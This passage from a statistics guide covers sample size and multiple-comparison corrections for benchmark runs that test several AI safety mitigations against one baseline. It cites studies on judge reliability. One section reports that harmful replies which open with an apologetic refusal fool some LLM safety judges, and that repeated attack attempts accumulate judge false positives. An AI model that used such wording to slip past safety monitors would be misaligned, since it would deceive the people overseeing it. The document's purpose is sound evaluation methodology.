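A team that has a rough idea of how many mitigations work can use simulation to calculate power for its own case. Hunter and colleagues' software package, PUMP, does this for education trials. It extends a method from Porter's *Statistical Power in Evaluations That Investigate Effects on Multiple Outcomes* (2016) for one common trial design. Those trials measure a single programme on several outcomes. The same method works for a benchmark run, which measures several interventions on one outcome, because it needs only the test statistics.

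PUMP draws the test statistics directly instead of using the simplest method, which is to generate complete artificial datasets and analyse each one. For the example with 203 items, it draws 12 numbers from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 3.46 (ten points divided by the standard error) for a mitigation that works and zero for one that does not. The team converts the numbers to p-values, applies Holm's procedure and records which mitigations pass. After about 10,000 repetitions, a mitigation's power is the share of runs in which it passed. The same records give the chance that at least one mitigation passes and the chance that all do.

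To find a sample size, PUMP starts with a range from the uncorrected formula's answer (134 here) to the Bonferroni formula's (234). It simulates power at five points, fits a curve through them and tries the n at which the curve meets the target power. It then refits the curve with each new result until the simulated power is within one percentage point of the target.

The team has to supply two inputs that the formula does not need: the correlation between the test statistics and the number of mitigations that work. The correlation is positive here because the mitigations share a baseline. For the number that work, it makes sense to try several values. When Hunter and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one success, they count false positives as successes so that the definition does not depend on which effects are real. For a team looking for a working mitigation, it is more useful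 to count only true positives.

Ready-made tools exist for trials with several treatments and one control group, a design closer to that of a benchmark run. *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* (Grayling and Wason, 2020) describes one that handles several corrections and several kinds of power. But each patient in such trials normally receives only one treatment, so the comparisons are unpaired and the calculated sample sizes would be about twice what the example needs.

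Even in medicine, where sample-size calculations are routine, many researchers leave the correction out of them. *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* reviewed 97 trials and found that 34 had adjusted their sample size for multiple comparisons, 24 of them using Bonferroni's correction. Researchers in some of the other 63 trials may have had good reasons not to adjust, for example if they treated each comparison as a separate question.

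### A worked case from optimisation

Campelo and Wanner used the mean design in their study of a scheduling algorithm that improves a schedule by making six kinds of small changes. They compared the full algorithm with 21 variants, each lacking one or two of these kinds of changes, before the follow-up with seven variants described earlier.

They set the smallest relevant difference at a standardised 0.5 and the mean power at 80%, which required 57 test problems. A worst-case design would have required 65. They used only 57 of the 200 available problems, partly to keep the rest for testing later improvements.

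After Holm's correction, 12 of the 21 comparisons were significant, while 14 had uncorrected p-values below 0.05. The weakest significant effect had an estimated standardised difference of 0.41, and the strongest non-significant one had 0.29. Campelo and Wanner take this as a sign that the experiment had the planned sensitivity. This is weak evidence, because the boundary between significant and non-significant estimates depends on the number of problems and the thresholds, not on the true effects. With 57 problems, an estimate has to reach about 0.42 to pass the strictest threshold, and a true effect of exactly that size would pass it only about half the time.

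The follow-up examined three kinds of change that had seemed to make no difference. This time Campelo and Wanner fixed the sample size first, using all 200 problems, and then calculated how small a difference they could detect. Mean power was about 85% for a standardised difference of 0.25. None of the seven estimated differences was significant, and the largest was 0.15. Power was close to 80% even at the strictest threshold, so the weakness of the mean design hardly matters here.

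A bigger concern is that the 200 problems included the original 57. The three kinds of change were chosen for the follow-up because removing them made little difference on those 57, so results on more than a quarter of the problems were already biased towards the conclusion. Using only the other 143 would have avoided this, but the mean power would have been about 70%. Fresh problems had been set aside in the original experiment for this purpose.

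### When harmful responses are rare

The running example has a baseline attack success rate of 30%. Against a well-defended model, the rate may be closer to 1%, so a mitigation that halves it lowers it by only 0.5 percentage points.

Kaur calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a fall in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, using 8,000 simulated runs for each combination of suite and harm rate. Power was 22.6% on AdvBench, which has 520 harmful prompts, and 18.7% on HarmBench, which has 400. The highest power was 59.3%, for a suite with 2,100 questions. To reach 80% power, a team would need 3,679 prompts per system with a one-sided test at the 5% significance level, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

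These figures are for a single comparison. With 12 comparisons at the strictest threshold, a one-sided test needs about 7,200 items and a two-sided test about 8,200.

Kaur based her assumed harm rates on published estimates, which she describes as sparse. The eight suites also measure different things. One tests over-refusal, and the 2,100-question suite is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so its 59.3% is of little use for judging attacks. The results for AdvBench and HarmBench are easier to interpret but also depend on the assumed 1%. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites have adequate power to detect a halving.

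Kaur's calculation is also unpaired, and pairing can greatly reduce the number of items needed. In the best case, the mitigation makes half of the harmful responses safe and never makes a safe one harmful, so only 0.5% of items change. The exact McNemar test then needs about 2,300 items for 12 comparisons, compared with 8,200 without pairing. If the mitigation instead makes 0.7% of items safe and 0.2% harmful, the formula gives about 4,900 items, roughly twice as many as in the best case.

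The existing suites are too small even with paired comparisons. On 520 prompts, a baseline with a 1% harm rate gives about five harmful responses, and a mitigation that halves the rate would prevent two or three of them. The exact test needs six improvements for a single comparison, and the chance of getting them is about 5%. For the first of 12 comparisons under Holm's correction, it needs nine, and the chance is below 1%. Kaur's 22.6% is therefore optimistic for a team that uses the exact test.

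A team in this position can write several thousand more prompts or, with much less effort, use stronger attacks that raise the baseline rate. If stronger attacks raised the baseline rate to 30% and the mitigation still halved it, the unpaired formula would give a requirement of about 205 items for 12 comparisons. But the result would apply to those attacks, and a mitigation that halves harm under them might not halve it in ordinary use.

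## Noise from repeated answers, training runs and judges

The sample-size formula uses a single number for the variance of the item scores, 0.17 in the example. Some of that variance comes from differences between requests, because a mitigation helps on some and not on others. The rest comes from randomness in the answers, because language models normally generate text partly at random, and the same system can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Averaging over repeated answers to each request reduces only the variance from this randomness.

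### Splitting the variance

Miller divides the variance of a score into the variance of the items' expected scores and the average variance of the answers to one item. In a comparison, each system adds its own answer variance:

variance = item variance + baseline answer variance/a + mitigation answer variance/b,

where a and b are the numbers of answers per item from the baseline and the mitigation. The item variance describes how much the mitigation's expected effect differs from item to item. Suppose it is 0.05 in the example, and the answer variances are 0.07 for the baseline and 0.05 for the mitigation. With one answer each, the total is again 0.17.

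A team can estimate the answer variance by running the baseline twice. If a system responds harmfully to an item with probability p, its answer variance on that item is p(1 − p), and two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The answer variance is therefore half the share of items whose outcome changes between runs. An answer variance of 0.07 means 14% of items change when the team reruns the unmodified baseline, compared with 18% when it adds a mitigation that works.

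Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured answer noise and item noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. The benchmarks in the study all score correctness, and safety benchmarks may differ. For example, a filter that blocks one style of attack and misses another would have a large item variance.

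Miller advises against reducing answer noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each item's expected score becomes 0 or 1 and the item variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per item was already 1/4, so the team gains no precision and can no longer reduce the noise with repeats. Wang saw a similar shift on a coding benchmark, where most of the noise came from the items at a temperature of 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

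### Repeated answers are not new items

If a team collects five answers from each system on each of 100 items and tests them as 500 independent pairs, it is doing what Campelo and Wanner call pseudoreplication. They insist that the sample size is the number of test problems, however many times each algorithm runs on them.

In the example, the correct standard error for this design is 2.7 points, but the pooled calculation gives 1.8. If a mitigation helped on some requests and hurt on others, with no average effect and the same variances, the pooled test would have a false positive rate of about 5% at Holm's first threshold of 0.42%. With 12 such mitigations and independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 47%, so pooling five answers would undo the correction.

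The opposite shortcut is to run the whole benchmark several times and use the spread of the scores as the standard error. This measures answer noise but not item noise, because every run uses the same items. The shortcut would give a standard error of 1.5 points here.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals, based only on reruns, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

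The correct analysis averages each system's scores on each item, subtracts one system's average from the other's, and tests the per-item differences. These averages can be fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies, and the paired t-test is the natural replacement.

### When repeats stop helping

Miller's rule is to stop adding answers once the answer variance divided by the number of answers is small compared with the item variance. The table applies the variance formula to the example, with 12 comparisons and 80% power at the strictest threshold.

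| Answers per item from the baseline | Answers per item from each mitigation | Items needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 234 | 3,042 |
| 3 | 1 | 170 | 2,550 |
| 5 | 1 | 157 | 2,669 |
| 2 | 2 | 152 | 3,952 |
| 5 | 5 | 102 | 6,630 |
| 10 | 10 | 86 | 11,180 |

Even with unlimited answers per item, the team would need 69 items. Collecting five answers per item from every system cuts the number of items needed by more than half but more than doubles the total number of answers. This could still be worthwhile if an expert has to write each item and generating answers costs little.

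All 12 comparisons use the baseline's answers, so a second baseline answer makes every comparison more precise. It adds one answer per item, compared with 12 for a second answer from every mitigation. Using three baseline answers per item minimizes the total number of answers. Using five requires slightly more answers but 13 fewer items.

Campelo and Wanner's rule divides runs between two algorithms on one test problem in proportion to the standard deviations of their results. Their procedure starts with a few runs of each algorithm. It then finds the pair whose difference has the largest standard error, adds one run of whichever algorithm in that pair has too few under the rule, and repeats until every standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

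The rule needs adjusting for a safety benchmark because it applies to one pair at a time. Unadjusted, it would give the baseline only about 1.2 times as many answers as each mitigation (the square root of 0.07/0.05). The baseline is used in all 12 comparisons, which multiplies that ratio by √12, to about four. This is the best ratio for a fixed set of items. If the team can add items, three baseline answers for each mitigation answer are enough, as in the table.

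The procedure also estimates a standard deviation for each problem from a few runs. That works for algorithms that return a numerical score, but a system that responds harmfully one time in five has a 51% chance of giving three safe answers in a row, which would make its estimated standard deviation on that item zero. Using one average for each system across all items is safer.

### How unstable refusals are

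In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language-model judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. With only two labels, the average share of such prompts falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as harmful, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe.

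A team can't put these shares into the formula because they are not answer variances. A prompt with one harmful answer in 20 and a prompt with ten both count as unstable, but their answer variances are about 0.05 and 0.25.

At a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label between seeds, probably because of small numerical differences in GPU calculations. Some of the changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the judge assigned mixed labels to the answers for nine of those prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with one prompt in 643.

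Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt at most settings, because a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1 matched the majority of five only 90% of the time. This is good advice for a team that needs the right label for each prompt, for example to decide which requests to add to a filter. A comparison of average rates doesn't need every label to be right, so one answer per prompt for each mitigation can still be the best use of the budget.

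Repeated answers also matter if attackers can try again. Among the 454 prompt-model pairs that produced at least one fully compliant answer, the median expected number of tries to get one was two. Averaging five answers measures the risk from a single try. A team concerned about repeated attempts could instead count an item as harmful if any of the five answers is harmful. This measure has a different baseline rate and variance, so the team should choose between the two before the run.

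### Mitigations that need training

Some mitigations fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Training uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the data, and a seed determines those numbers. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the team will deploy the exact model it tested, one training run is enough. If it claims that the training method makes models safer, the run is a sample of one, and the variance of the estimate becomes

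0.17/n + seed variance/number of training runs.

The second term does not contain n, because a seed can shift the results on many items together. Wang checked for such shifts by comparing models that differed only in their training seed. If seed noise were independent across items, about 5% of pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher on one question-answering benchmark and lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

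The limited evidence on safety scores suggests that the shifts between seeds vary a great deal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used harmless data to train five models with different seeds for each of several set-ups. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, with a standard deviation of about four points. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three safety-training recipes. The largest gap between seeds at any stage of training was 2.3 points for unsafe responses and 8.0 for over-refusal.

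Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found closer agreement between seeds. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on harmful medical advice and measured how far the share of aligned answers fell on questions about self-interest. It fell 12.1 points with one seed and 12.4 with another. But each estimate had an interval of about four points either way, so a seed effect of two points could have gone unnoticed.

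The average can also hide differences between training runs. As the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates, two runs can leave a model vulnerable to different attacks. The requests that one fine-tuned model refuses may therefore be a poor guide to what the model from the next run will refuse.

Suppose the seed standard deviation is two points and the team trains one model per mitigation. A mitigation with no average effect should pass Holm's first threshold 0.42% of the time. If the test ignores seed variation, it would instead pass about 2% of the time on 234 items and about 23% on 2,000. The rate rises because the larger benchmark measures that one model's score more precisely, including the part that came from the seed.

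Adding items to the benchmark cannot make up for too few training runs. Detecting a ten-point fall with 80% power under the strictest threshold requires a standard error of at most 2.7 points. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2.7 points or more, one training run per mitigation is not enough on a benchmark of any size. If it is four points, the team needs at least three runs per mitigation, even with unlimited items.

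The team also has to estimate the seed variance, and three runs give a very poor estimate. When seed noise dominates, a t-test based on three runs of one mitigation requires a difference of 15.4 standard errors to pass Holm's first threshold. Five runs reduce this to 5.9. If the 12 training recipes are similar enough to share one seed variance, the team can estimate it from all 36 runs together, and the required difference falls to about 3.2 standard errors.

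### Prompt wording

A prompt-based mitigation raises the same issue, because one instruction can be worded in many ways. A test of a single wording only supports a claim about that wording, so a team that wants to make a claim about the underlying idea should write several versions and treat each one like a separate training run.

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, tested seven open models with and without an instruction to be harmless, a template for the start of the reply, and several attacks. These small changes could shift attack success rates significantly. But adding an instruction changes more than the wording, so the results probably overstate the noise from paraphrases.

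Messing's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, come closer to isolating the effect of rewording. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses broke off before giving an answer. Messing excluded that version, but counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to prompts from under 3% to 70%. A team should therefore read some of the responses to each version before averaging across versions.

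The template used for every benchmark item matters less when both systems receive the same one. A template that makes both systems refuse more often has little effect on the difference between them, unless it also changes how well the mitigation works.

### Random and systematic judge error

Kaplan and Messing seem to disagree about how much noise comes from the judge. Kaplan had a language model judge classify the same 600 replies twice, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In his comparisons, the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the judge.

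Messing had three judges score 141 responses from MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark, using five versions of the judging instructions. Differences related to the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5% on its own, although some wordings suited particular judges better than others. This is compatible with Kaplan's result, because Kaplan measured how often a judge disagrees with itself, while Messing measured how much judges disagree with one another.

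A judge's disagreement with itself averages out over many items, but a difference between judges does not. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Messing used one judge and one version of the instructions to build 95% intervals for the average over three judges and five versions. The intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the one judge's average.

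Across Messing's safety and political-ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than his corrected ones. Those percentages describe the score of a single system, so they don't apply to a comparison between two systems. When one judge scores both systems, much of its general strictness or leniency cancels out of the difference. Messing acknowledges that his method leaves out a judge's tendency to treat different systems differently, which would not cancel.

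Judge errors that occur at the same rates for both systems make real effects harder to detect, but they do not create false ones. If the judge misses 20% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a true fall of ten points appears as a fall of 7.5. The team would then need about 1.8 times as many items if the variance stayed the same.

### When an intervention changes the judge's errors

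False findings appear when the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on the other. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested eight judges on 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, after adding text before or after each reply. When a harmful reply began with a short refusal such as "I can't help with that", GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Its verdicts changed only 0.5% of the time when it scored the same reply again. The same opening changed 0.4% of a Claude model's verdicts.

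Suppose a mitigation does nothing except make the model open every harmful reply with that sentence. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the attack success rate would appear to fall from 30% to 24%. The chance that this useless mitigation passes Holm's first threshold grows with the benchmark:

| Items | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8% |
| 234 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

These figures assume the example's variance of 0.17. Correcting for 12 comparisons only delays the false finding.

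Refusal training could easily produce apologetic openings, since it teaches models to apologise and decline. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording misled most of the judges tested. Judges that agreed more closely with humans were not necessarily more resistant. A team can test for this in advance by adding its mitigations' typical phrases to harmful replies and checking whether the verdicts change.

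*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that an attack can accumulate false positives from a judge by generating many candidates. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and its errors are independent, an attack that produces 100 safe responses per item has a 63% chance of being falsely counted as successful on that item, while one that produces a single safe response has a 1% chance. A comparison between the two therefore mostly measures the number of tries.

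### Correcting the judge with human labels

Arawjo found that tests on raw judge scores can produce the most false positives when the judge agrees closely with human raters. In his simulations with five-point ratings, false positives peaked at an agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false positive rate could still be about 37% at a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.81.

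He also found the problem in real data. Six judges from different providers scored 860 student essays on four topics, and he averaged their scores. Agreement with trained raters was substantial, with a weighted kappa of 0.66 in the sample he describes. After Holm's correction, three of the six differences between topics were significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.0003. The trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06, and averaging their scores did not remove this shared bias.

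Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a random sample of human labels to estimate the judge's error and subtract it. In its simplest form, for one mitigation,

corrected difference = judge's average difference on all items + average of (human difference − judge's difference) on the labelled items.

If the judge is too lenient towards the mitigation's style, the bias raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount on average, so it cancels. The team does not need to know what caused the bias. The standard error includes the uncertainty in the second term, which simply subtracting the estimated bias from every score would leave out. A refinement gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

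On the essays, the corrected test for any difference between topics had a p-value of 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, each time with a different random sample of 30 labelled essays per topic. The test was significant in 5% of the repeats, which is the rate expected at the 5% significance level when there is no effect.

The correction requires many human labels. Arawjo gives a formula for their effective number:

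effective labels = L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)),

where L is the number of labelled items, N is the number the judge scored and ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores. For a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between their item-by-item differences, which can be weaker than their agreement on single responses. He suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, and abandoning the judge below 0.2.

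To match 234 fully human-labelled items with a judge that scores 2,000, the team would have to label 101 items by hand if ρ² is 0.6 and 148 if it is 0.4. Paired tests need human labels for the same items under every system, so the 13 systems would need 1,313 or 1,924 labels in total. Labelling all 234 items by hand would take 3,042 labels but require generating far fewer responses. The judge saves human work, but much less than you would expect from its price per label.

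Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items per condition, which is too few for this family of comparisons. A mitigation that works would change the outcome of only about five of 30 items, too few to meet a significance threshold of 0.42%. The labelled items must also be a random sample. If the team labels only the responses that look doubtful, or adjusts the judge's instructions after seeing the labels, the estimated error no longer applies to the rest of the benchmark.

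## Using the correlation between comparisons to gain power

Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate even if the 12 comparisons depend on each other in the worst possible way. In a benchmark run they are usually positively correlated, which is far from the worst case, so Holm's thresholds are stricter than they need to be. Other methods use the correlation to set looser thresholds while keeping the error rate at 5%.

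### Where the correlation comes from

The comparisons are correlated because they use the same items and the same baseline answers. If the benchmark happens to contain many requests that filters catch easily, every filter looks better than it would on other items.

Two comparisons have in common all of the variance from the baseline's answers (0.07 of the total of 0.17 in the example) and some of the item variance (0.05), so

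correlation = (0.07 + r × 0.05) / 0.17,

where r is the correlation between the two mitigations' expected effects across items. The result is 0.41 if the mitigations help on unrelated requests and 0.71 if they help on the same ones. For useless mitigations that amount to rerunning the baseline, it is exactly 0.5, because half of the noise in each comparison comes from the baseline.

If none of the 12 mitigations has any effect, Holm's procedure has a family-wise error rate of about 3.8% when the correlation between comparisons is 0.5, and 2.8% when it is 0.7. Methods that account for the correlation gain power by letting this rate rise to the allowed 5%.

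### False positives that arrive together

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it concentrates them in fewer runs. The table shows this for 12 useless mitigations, each tested at 5% without correction.

| | Independent comparisons | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of false improvements | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of at least one | 26% | 16% |
| Chance of three or more | 0.3% | 3.3% |

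Suppose the baseline's attack success rate comes out two standard errors too high because of randomness in its answers, which happens in about 2% of runs. Each useless mitigation then has a 22% chance of looking significantly better, so the team should expect two or three false improvements. Several mitigations that pass at once don't necessarily confirm one another, because they may all be benefiting from the same unlucky baseline run.

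Extra baseline answers reduce this risk too. With three baseline answers per item, the correlation from the baseline alone falls from 0.41 to 0.19.

### What clinical trials do about a shared control group

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare several treatments with one control group. *Recommendations on multiple testing adjustment in multi-arm trials* (Howard, Brown and colleagues, 2018) calculates the error rates for two useless treatments and three groups of equal size, where the correlation is again 0.5. Compared with running two separate trials, sharing a control group lowers the chance of at least one false positive from 9.75% to 9.08%, but raises the chance that both treatments falsely appear superior from 0.06% to 0.46%, about seven times as high.

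The usual corrections leave this second figure above its level in separate trials, at 0.18% with Bonferroni, 0.20% with Dunnett's test and 0.39% with Holm's procedure, which relaxes its threshold after the first false positive. Howard and colleagues calculate that matching two separate trials would require both p-values to be below 0.0118. In their example, this stricter standard raises the trial's size from 1,224 patients to 1,680, slightly more than the 1,632 that two separate trials would need.

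They recommend this standard only if two positive results will serve as separate evidence for one claim. It would apply to a benchmark team that tested two wordings of a safety instruction and cited both successes as evidence for the underlying idea.

For ordinary family-wise correction, their advice depends on the claim. They advise correcting across two doses of one drug, because success with either would lead to promotion of the drug, but not across different drugs, because nobody would correct across them if they had separate trials. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, also argue that correction should not be compulsory for distinct treatments. According to Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues (2026), in *The use of complex clinical trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar position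 on trials of several treatments for one disease, while European guidelines mention the issue but give no detailed advice.

A team's own 12 mitigations remain one family of comparisons because the team will announce whichever works. They are closer to several doses of one drug, whereas a public leaderboard to which 12 companies each submit a product resembles a trial of distinct drugs.

Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, propose controlling the false discovery rate as a compromise. The shared control makes that less reassuring, because an unlucky baseline can fill a single run with false discoveries.

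### Dunnett's test

Charles Dunnett published a test for this design in 1955, in *Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*. The test uses the correlation between the 12 test statistics to set the critical value, rather than dividing α by 12. When no mitigation has an effect, the largest statistic exceeds this value in only 5% of runs. Published tables such as *Critical Values of the Dunnett Test* (2015) stop at nine treatments, but software can calculate the value for 12. The item counts below use the same paired formula as before, with 80% power.

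| Method for 12 comparisons | Critical value (standard errors) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, or Holm's first step | 2.87 | 234 |
| Dunnett, correlation 0.5 | 2.77 | 222 |
| Dunnett, correlation 0.7 | 2.65 | 208 |

At a correlation of 0.5, Dunnett's test requires 12 fewer items, a saving of about 5%. Since all 13 systems answer each item, that is 156 fewer responses. The small saving may explain why few researchers use the test. Of the 34 trials in *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* that adjusted their sample size, only three used Dunnett's method.

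The basic version applies one critical value to every comparison, so it can pass fewer mitigations than Holm's procedure. In the earlier table of 12 p-values, it would pass four mitigations at a correlation of 0.5, compared with five under Holm's procedure. A step-down version recalculates the critical value for the remaining comparisons after each success, which makes it at least as powerful as Holm's. It lowers mitigation 6's adjusted p-value from 0.063 to 0.0501, which narrowly fails, but mitigation 6 would pass at a correlation of 0.6.

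The standard tables assume a correlation of 0.5, which equal group sizes produce in a trial but nothing in a benchmark run guarantees. If the comparisons were independent, a critical value of 2.77 would give a family-wise error rate of 6.5%, so the team should estimate the correlations from its item-level differences. The calculation also needs many discordant pairs because it relies on a normal approximation.

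### Shaffer's procedure for comparing every pair

When a team compares every pair of systems, some combinations of true and false null hypotheses are impossible. If systems A and B have different attack success rates, system C cannot have the same rate as both. Holm's procedure does not use this constraint, so with three systems it tests the second-smallest p-value at 2.5% after rejecting the first null hypothesis. Juliet Shaffer's procedure tests it at 5%, because at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true.

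Comparing 13 systems gives 78 pairs. If any two systems differ, at most 12 can share the same rate, so at most 66 null hypotheses can be true. Shaffer's procedure can then test the second-smallest p-value at α/66, a threshold that Holm's procedure reaches only at the 13th-smallest. Shaffer's procedure works with any valid pairwise test, including the exact McNemar test, and makes no assumption about correlation.

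Shaffer's procedure gives no benefit over Holm's when comparing 12 mitigations with one baseline. Any subset of the 12 could be ineffective, so every combination of true and false null hypotheses is possible and Shaffer's thresholds are the same as Holm's.

### Estimating the joint distribution by resampling

Westfall–Young and Romano–Wolf procedures estimate the distribution of the largest statistic from the data, so nobody has to specify the correlations. *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) gives this as the reason that Romano–Wolf is less conservative than Bonferroni or Holm. A permutation version for paired benchmark data works as follows:

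1. For each item, list the 12 differences between the baseline and the mitigations, scored 1, 0 or −1 as in the paired test.
2. For each mitigation, add up the differences, ignore the sign of the total, and divide by the square root of the number of discordant pairs. This is the size of McNemar's z.
3. Toss a coin for each item. If it lands tails, reverse the signs of all 12 differences for that item.
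4. Recalculate the 12 statistics and record the largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times. The critical value is the level that the largest statistic exceeds in at most 5% of repetitions.
6. Every mitigation whose original statistic is above the critical value passes. Remove those mitigations, find the largest statistic among the rest in each repetition, and compare again. Stop when no further mitigation passes.

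Reversing all 12 signs together preserves the correlation between comparisons. Ten thousand repetitions are enough because the method estimates a 5% tail, rather than the 0.4% tail required for a bootstrap p-value under Holm's procedure.

*Debiased and Simultaneous Inference for Heterogeneous Factorial Effect Modifiers* (2026) outlines why stepping down keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Every useless mitigation is still in the set when the first false positive occurs, so the critical value at that step is at least as high as the critical value for the useless mitigations alone. The largest statistic among the useless mitigations exceeds their own critical value in only 5% of runs.

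The method also accounts for mitigations that change few outcomes. A filter that changes only three outcomes cannot have a statistic above √3, or about 1.73, so it does not raise the critical value for the other mitigations, whereas Holm's procedure would still count it in K.

Romano–Wolf procedures use the same step-down method but usually use the bootstrap instead of sign flips. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) explains that they subtract the effects estimated from the original data so that the resampled statistics show what chance alone would produce.

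### When sign flipping is exact

For a single mitigation, sign flipping reproduces the exact McNemar test. With several mitigations, it is exact only if each item's whole list of differences across the mitigations that have no effect is as likely as the same list with every sign reversed. Equal attack success rates do not guarantee this symmetry.

For example, if the baseline is harmful on 30% of items, two useless mitigations might each change 9% of all items from harmful to safe and 9% from safe to harmful, independently of each other given the baseline's outcome. Both would make the same item safe on 2.7% of items but make the same item harmful on only 1.2%, because the changes to harmful are spread over the other 70% of items. Sign flipping treats these two events as equally common.

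The flips do preserve the variances and correlations, so the critical value becomes accurate as the number of discordant pairs grows. When there are few discordant pairs, Holm's procedure with exact McNemar p-values is safer because its guarantee does not depend on this symmetry.

If items come in clusters, one coin toss should set the signs for a whole cluster. Items within a cluster may then depend on each other in any way, and the symmetry condition applies to the cluster's whole set of differences. The divisor in step 2 becomes the square root of the sum of squared cluster totals. With eight clusters there are only 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 2/256 = 0.0078. The team compares this value directly with 5%, so a mitigation could still pass. Under Holm's procedure, an unadjusted p-value of 0.0078 would miss the first threshold of 0.0042.

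### What simulations found

Earlier comparisons, according to *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for p-values and confidence intervals* (2021), found that the Holm, Hochberg and Hommel procedures perform very similarly, but they left out Romano–Wolf. Arawjo included it among 11 options for AI evaluations. He simulated comparisons of every pair among 3 to 20 systems, with 500 repetitions per setting, and also drew samples from real benchmark results for three or five models. His measure of power is the chance that the best system differs significantly from every other one. These are his averages for yes-or-no outcomes:

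| Method | Error rate, simulated data | Power, simulated data | Error rate, real data | Power, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 3.8% | 14.4% |

Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. On the real data, Romano–Wolf's error rate was 7.8% with 10 items and 2.5% with 30. He advises against Westfall–Young because it is much slower and its error rate reached 6.9% on simulated yes-or-no data with 50 items.

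Arawjo's results give little reason to prefer Romano–Wolf to Shaffer's procedure for comparing every pair. The two had almost identical power on all three types of simulated data, and Shaffer's had more power on the real data. But he did not test the all-against-one design, where Shaffer's procedure has no advantage over Holm's and the choice is between Holm's and resampling.

He makes an exception if any system has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome. He then recommends Shaffer's procedure for every comparison, because Romano–Wolf can produce too many false positives. On 234 items, a mitigation that cuts attack success to 2% or less would trigger this exception. For the 12 mitigations, that means going back to Holm's procedure.

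The bootstrap again did badly for simultaneous confidence intervals. On simulated yes-or-no data with 15 items, its intervals based on the largest statistic all contained their true values in only 78% of runs, instead of 95%. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which calculates each of the K intervals at a confidence level of 0.95^(1/K). For 12 comparisons that is 99.57%, almost the same as Bonferroni's 99.58%.

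### When the gain is worth the effort

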